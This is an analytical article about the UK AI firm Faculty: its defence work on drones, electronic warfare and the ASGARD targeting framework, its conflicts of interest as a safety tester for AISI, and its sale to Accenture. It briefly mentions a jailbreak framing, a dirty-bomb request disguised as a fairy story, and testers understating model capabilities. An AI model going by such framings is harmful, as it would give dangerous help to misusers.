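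Van der Lem linked the partnership to defence in the interview with Coulter the following March. Faculty and Mistral planned to introduce each other to potential clients in their home markets, and van der Lem called language models an "important part of the arsenal of solutions" for armed forces. A commander planning an operation might ask one how farmers would react to a tank crossing their fields, or what would happen if troops blockaded a bridge. Neither firm has named a military customer for the partnership. Faculty claims that its earlier experiments for Dstl laid the foundation for a secure language model for the ministry, but nothing on record connects that project with Mistral.

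The agreement with Leonardo UK, part of an Italian defence group, is more clearly military. The companies announced it on 12 May 2025, according to UK Defence Journal. Their first projects were to develop sensors that point themselves without a remote operator. Defence Online (2025) reported that they would also look at AI for electronic warfare equipment on combat aircraft, a field in which Leonardo already sells decoys and a jamming system. Leonardo agreed to give Faculty access to data, test equipment and secure facilities. TechMarketView (2025) reported that the deal built on earlier Faculty projects in electronic warfare, but did not identify who had paid for them.

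### Faculty's place in the ASGARD programme

Faculty is one of 26 firms the ministry has approved as suppliers for ASGARD, a British Army programme to find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. The award notice from the Ministry of Defence (2026), published on 14 January 2026, lists the company under its registered name, Faculty Science Limited. The list also includes Hadean, Leonardo and the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing.

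The award gives Faculty a place on a framework agreement, under which any orders would be placed later as call-offs. The ministry can spend up to £180 million through the framework during its initial period but has not committed to spending any of it. The notice lists the value of each firm's contract as £1, evidently as a placeholder. It describes the initial period as four years, but the listed dates, 26 January 2026 to 26 January 2029, cover only three. The framework has five categories of work, from data integration to finished applications, and the notice does not specify which of them Faculty may supply. The ministry may also use the framework for work outside ASGARD.

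Computer Weekly described the awards as contracts to develop "autonomous targeting systems". The Ministry of Defence's description is narrower. Its *DDAI/010 Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* divides the process of attacking a target into "Sense-Decide-Effect" and places the framework in the "Decide" stage. The suppliers are to provide software that helps land forces make decisions, and the description does not call for weapons that attack without a person's approval. Even so, this is the closest documented link between Faculty and targeting, because the "Decide" stage includes choosing what to attack, whereas identifying and tracking objects belong mainly to the "Sense" stage.

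Software that only recommends targets leaves the final decision with a person, as the ministry's policy appears to require. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting would still erode human oversight and "inevitably mean more civilian casualties". Whether it does depends largely on how much time and information the person has to question a recommendation. Computer Weekly asked the ministry what it was doing to prevent such harm and received no reply.

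## Whether Faculty's roles conflict, and its sale to Accenture, 2025 to 2026

The Guardian's January 2025 article was mainly about drones, but the critics in it were at least as worried by how many parts of government Faculty served at once. Natalie Bennett, the Green peer, told the paper that one company was "doing both roles at the same time" by winning many government contracts for AI while also testing language models for AISI. She linked this to her party's older complaints about a "revolving door" between industry and government, which included gas company staff being loaned to work on energy policy.

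Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, argued that firms supporting AISI needed to avoid organisational conflicts of interest, in which a firm's other business could bias its work for a client or the firm could exploit what it learns from that work. He said Faculty therefore had to explain how it kept its advice to AISI unbiased and how it avoided using the knowledge elsewhere. He also warned that Britain was relying on technology firms' "self-restraint".

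The Guardian mentioned an earlier Politico report in which experts had raised a possible conflict in Faculty's work for AISI. The Guardian did not give the report's date, the experts' names or their reasons, so the mention adds little to the case that a conflict exists. DSIT declined to comment on individual commercial contracts.

The criticism combines three charges that need different answers: that Faculty's business with AI developers could bias its tests of their models, that knowledge gained at AISI could help Faculty sell its services elsewhere, and that a company with a safety role should not also work for the military.

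### Testing models and selling them

The charge of bias assumes that Faculty gains when organisations adopt a developer's models, that bad test results could reduce that gain, and that a tester has enough freedom to influence the results.

There is good evidence that Faculty gains. It had been OpenAI's technical integration partner since March 2023, and the Guardian described its business as reselling models, notably OpenAI's, and advising on their use. Sam Altman describes Faculty, on the page advertising its AI safety services, as one of the trusted teams that help show OpenAI's models meet the company's own safety standards.

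It is less clear that bad results would harm Faculty much. AISI looks mainly for severe dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make biological weapons, and a retailer choosing a model to answer customers' emails may not care about those. But a bad result could delay a model's release or encourage stricter regulation, either of which would also affect the firms that resell the model.

Testers have freedom in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published before it changed its name, AISI says that much depends on this effort and treats the right amount for each model as an open question. Expert red teaming also usually covers each scenario only once. A tester who gave up early would make a model look safer than it was, and AISI might not notice.

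The government replied that "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". The Guardian quoted this without giving a speaker or date. Faculty has built specialised models, such as the Islamic State video detector, but the statement is true of the frontier models that AISI tests. Faculty did not build those, so it was not assessing its own models.

But the government's statement rules out only the conflict that would come from building models. Faculty still has a reason to want the models it resells to pass safety tests. This conflict is smaller than a developer's, because Faculty could offer its clients another developer's models instead, and it would risk its own reputation by recommending an unsafe one.

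A better defence of Faculty is that developers hire outside testers to find faults before the public does, so a tester known for missing them would lose its value to both developers and AISI. AISI can also check a contractor's work with its own staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. That is reassuring about AISI, but it is weak evidence about Faculty, whose last known contract there ended more than a year earlier.

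Faculty's judgement probably mattered most in 2023, when the taskforce had few researchers of its own. *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (Dean, 2023), which reproduces the government's October 2023 announcement, describes Faculty's task more clearly than the award notice does. Faculty was to study how far language models could "uplift a novice bad actor's capability" and how future systems might increase the risk. The taskforce planned to use its contractors' findings in discussions with governments and AI companies at the Bletchley Park summit. Nothing suggests that Faculty softened its findings, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

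#### How much Faculty depended on each client

Faculty had sales of £32 million in the year to March 2024 and lost £4.4 million. The Guardian counted at least £26.6 million in disclosed public contracts, but these covered several years, so the total cannot be compared directly with one year's sales. Computing's later estimate of £45 million over three years would average £15 million a year, nearly half of Faculty's sales in 2023–24. This average may be too high, because contract values are often upper limits.

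AISI was a minor client by comparison. Its first two contracts with Faculty fell almost entirely within that financial year and were worth £1.54 million together, or about 5% of Faculty's sales. Faculty could have done without AISI's business, but not without the public sector's as a whole. The best measure of Faculty's financial interest would be its income from OpenAI and from reselling OpenAI's models, which is not public.

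The Guardian's ultimate owner, the Scott Trust, invested in Mercuri VC, a venture capital firm with a minority stake in Faculty. The newspaper disclosed this in the article, and a critical story was unlikely to raise the value of the stake.

### Using knowledge from AISI elsewhere

Faculty's third AISI contract is the best evidence that it learned things its competitors could not. In the award notice, DSIT (2024) described the supplier as a "significant strategic collaborator" of the safeguards team, "directly contributing key information" to AISI's models of system security. The survey of closed models' defences would be valuable to anyone who sells AI security.

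Faculty sells AI safety services at £700 to £3,000 a day, according to its entry in G-Cloud 14, a government catalogue of cloud services. It does not always separate the staff who test AI from those who build it. The summary of its job advertisement for an *Associate (Safety)* describes a role that combines evaluating frontier models with designing AI tools for government.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the staff use again in later jobs. If they become better at finding weaknesses in models, their next client benefits, and so does the public if that client is a hospital or a ministry. Every consultancy works this way. It would be much more serious if Faculty used AISI's unpublished tests to help a developer prepare for them, because the developer could then pass without making its model safer. There is no evidence that Faculty has done this.

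AISI has published Inspect, its software for running model tests. Any competitor can use it, which reduces the advantage of working for AISI. Faculty's early contracts also did not stop others from competing. Small and medium-sized organisations made 13 of the 18 bids for AISI's £5 million research contract in July 2025, according to Find a Tender. Quality counted for 70% of the marks and price for 20%.

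Reputation is the one benefit that Faculty has visibly carried from one client to the next. When the government announced Faculty as an AI safety partner in 2023, it cited the firm's NHS and Home Office work. By 2025 Faculty's spokesperson was saying that governments, model developers and defence clients trusted the firm because of its safety expertise. This is ordinary marketing, but each public contract makes the next one easier to win.

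### Military work and the safety role

The objection to Faculty's military work is mostly about values. The work would create a conflict of interest only if it gave Faculty a reason to mislead AISI, and what is known of it hardly overlaps with Faculty's work for AISI. AISI tests general-purpose models for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, whereas Faculty's drone work involves smaller models that interpret camera images. The two kinds of work could overlap if Faculty advised AISI on a language model that it also hoped to sell to armed forces. Faculty's partnership with Mistral makes that possible, but no such case is on record.

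A critic can accept all this and still argue that the government should not give a safety role, and the public trust that comes with it, to a firm that will not rule out work on lethal drones. Faculty's spokesperson replied that the company had "rigorous ethical policies and internal processes" and a decade of experience in AI safety, including work against terrorism and child sexual abuse. The reply does not show which military projects those policies would forbid.

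Andrew van der Lem, Faculty's head of defence, made a more direct case to Coulter in March 2025. He argued that the armed forces keep the country safe and cannot benefit from new technology if companies refuse to supply it. The Guardian's story did not trouble him because many of the people who contacted Faculty afterwards had "treated it as an advert". He added that no employee had walked out or threatened to quit over defence work. At Google, by contrast, at least a dozen people resigned in 2018 over Project Maven, which used AI to make American drone strikes more precise.

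Van der Lem also described preventing misuse as part of the same job, giving the example that a language model should not explain how to build a radioactive "dirty bomb" even when the user disguises the request as a fairy story. AISI would agree. It recruits from the intelligence agencies, and its new name in 2025 included the word "security". Defence experience may well help a firm imagine how attackers think. But the objection on values does not depend on the firm's competence, so such experience does not answer it.

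### What the rules required

When AISI hired Faculty, the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 required public buyers to take appropriate measures to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest during a procurement. The rules mainly concerned conflicts on the buyer's side, such as an official owning shares in a bidder. Buyers also had to stop a firm that had helped prepare a competition from gaining an unfair advantage in it.

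It is unclear whether DSIT thought these duties applied to its two direct awards to Faculty. In both notices, it classed the purchase as outside the regulations but also relied on an exception within them. DSIT gave its reason for the January 2024 award in a separate notice on Find a Tender: "The services can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons."

DSIT had used the same sentence for its first award to Faculty. That month it also used the sentence, changing only the supplier's name, for a £235,084 contract with the American research organisation FutureHouse, also listed on Find a Tender, and for a £267,618 contract with Gryphon Scientific, recorded in DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024). The claim may have been true each time, but a stock sentence is weak evidence that DSIT had looked for other suppliers. DSIT did not mention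 conflicts of interest in any of the four notices.

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025 and made the duties more explicit. A buyer must now prepare a conflicts assessment, keep it under review and confirm in its public notices that it has done so, though it does not have to publish the assessment itself. A 2025 DSIT notice on Find a Tender, for a direct award to the Canadian research institute Mila, includes an entry for the assessment. If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage that the buyer cannot remove, the buyer must exclude that supplier.

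The Act would have changed little in Faculty's case. It still focuses on ministers, officials and advisers who influence an award, rather than on suppliers whose other clients might influence their work. The old regulations also still apply to orders placed through purchasing systems set up before the Act took effect, including the one AISI used for its £5 million contract in July 2025.

That leaves the contract as the main protection. The order form for the November 2024 survey incorporates the Core Terms of the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body. These terms require the supplier to avoid actual and potential conflicts of interest and to report any that arise promptly. The buyer can end the contract because of a conflict. The terms also forbid the supplier from exploiting the buyer's confidential information without consent. They therefore cover both bias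 and misuse of knowledge, but the buyer depends heavily on the supplier to report its own conflicts, which is close to the self-restraint that worried Sanchez-Graells.

The order form lists "None" under special terms, where the AI Safety Institute could have added stricter conditions. The institute could have asked Faculty to list the developers it worked for, keep the survey team off those accounts, or leave its partners' models to someone else. Faculty may have offered some of this in its bid, which is not public.

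The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out a more demanding standard in *Early lessons*. It argued that outside evaluations often draw legitimacy from "their independence and absence of conflicts of interest", and that they support public confidence by removing "real or perceived conflicts or biases". AISI was explaining its thinking, not setting a rule for suppliers. But if perceived conflicts matter, AISI needed to show how it had dealt with Faculty's ties to OpenAI, even if Faculty behaved well, and it has not done so publicly.

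#### Safeguards and questions in Parliament

The most specific safeguard on record that names Faculty applies to one person, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who owned Faculty shares. He joined AISI's advisory board in November 2023 and became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) shows that his terms as adviser required him to stay out of all public procurement decisions and to try to sell the shares as soon as reasonably possible, for no more than their price when he signed. He had sold them all by February 2025.

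These conditions came with the adviser's post, more than a year after he joined the board. The register does not show when he bought the shares or what rules applied to them while AISI was awarding contracts to Faculty, and there is no evidence that he had any part in those awards. The register also lists an indirect investment in Hadean, Faculty's drone partner, but does not specifically require him to sell it. The register may be incomplete, as Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford had told DSIT about a role at the advisory firm Hakluyt and that the department left it out. Clifford replied that DSIT's measures were adequate.

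In March 2025 a member of Parliament asked DSIT to publish the full November 2024 contract with Faculty and give its value. The reply by the minister Feryal Clark, *Faculty* (Clark, 2025), instead gave the value of a contract that began in February 2024, £2,344,378. Clark gave the same answer to a second question, on whether the science secretary had recused himself from decisions about the firm, and wrote that "ministers were not involved" in the award. The reply did not address Faculty's independence or describe the February 2024 contract, though its mention of the education secretary suggests that the work was for schools rather than AISI.

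No official review of Faculty's position at AISI has come to light. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department that had signed the contracts. AISI was to join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Any future review would probably have to start in that office.

### The sale to Accenture

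On 6 January 2026, Accenture, a consulting firm based in Dublin and listed in New York, agreed to buy Faculty. It completed the purchase in March. The companies did not disclose the price, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). About 400 employees were to move to Accenture. Marc Warner was to become Accenture's chief technology officer and, according to ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption*, join its global management committee.

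The two firms had worked together since 2023, when Accenture became the preferred partner for installing Frontier, Faculty's software for business decisions. Accenture planned to build Frontier into its main products. Warner promised to keep Faculty's focus on AI safety.

The sale broadens the charge of bias. Faculty had already worked on safety with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in December 2025 Accenture announced partnerships with both to bring their models to its corporate clients. Faculty's parent therefore gains from the success of at least two of the developers whose models AISI is most likely to test. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so no single developer is likely to matter as much to it as OpenAI could have mattered to Faculty, but AISI's business is also trivial to the group. The government's earlier reply, that Faculty builds no model of its own, is even less adequate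 now that Faculty's parent sells other developers' models around the world.

Keeping AISI's information within a small team would also be harder, because Faculty's former chief executive now helps set technology strategy for Accenture, which advises governments and large companies in many countries. The practical risk from the known contracts is limited, because the last of them ended a year before the sale closed and the models it covered are now out of date. New AISI work would need firmer barriers between teams than the standard terms require.

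Faculty's military work continued after the sale. The Ministry of Defence published Faculty's place on the ASGARD framework eight days after the deal was announced. Neither company has said publicly whether Faculty's employees can still opt out of defence projects, or whether Accenture will keep Faculty's rule of working only with Britain's allies.

Foreign ownership weakens Faculty's own argument about sovereignty in defence. In March 2025 van der Lem told Coulter that it was "really important for the UK and Europe to have sovereignty in defence", with a protected supply chain. He also recalled people praising Faculty as "a UK company" helping to protect the UK. Ten months later the firm agreed to sell itself to Accenture, a multinational based in Ireland. Faculty's ownership was already complicated, since its largest shareholder was a holding company registered in Guernsey, and an Irish-based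 parent arguably still fits the European half of the argument. The staff and the work can also stay in Britain. But a group that does most of its business elsewhere now decides what Faculty sells and to whom.

The deal needed regulatory approval. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block foreign purchases of British firms in sensitive fields, including AI and defence, or attach conditions to them. The deal closed in March, so it was not blocked, but this does not show whether ministers examined Faculty's work for AISI or the armed forces.

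The government has since put more money into British-owned alternatives. On 2 December 2026 it named the first two winners of a £180 million scheme to buy AI from British start-ups and smaller companies. One, the defence firm Arondite, received £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). With 400 staff, Faculty was probably too large for the scheme even before the sale.
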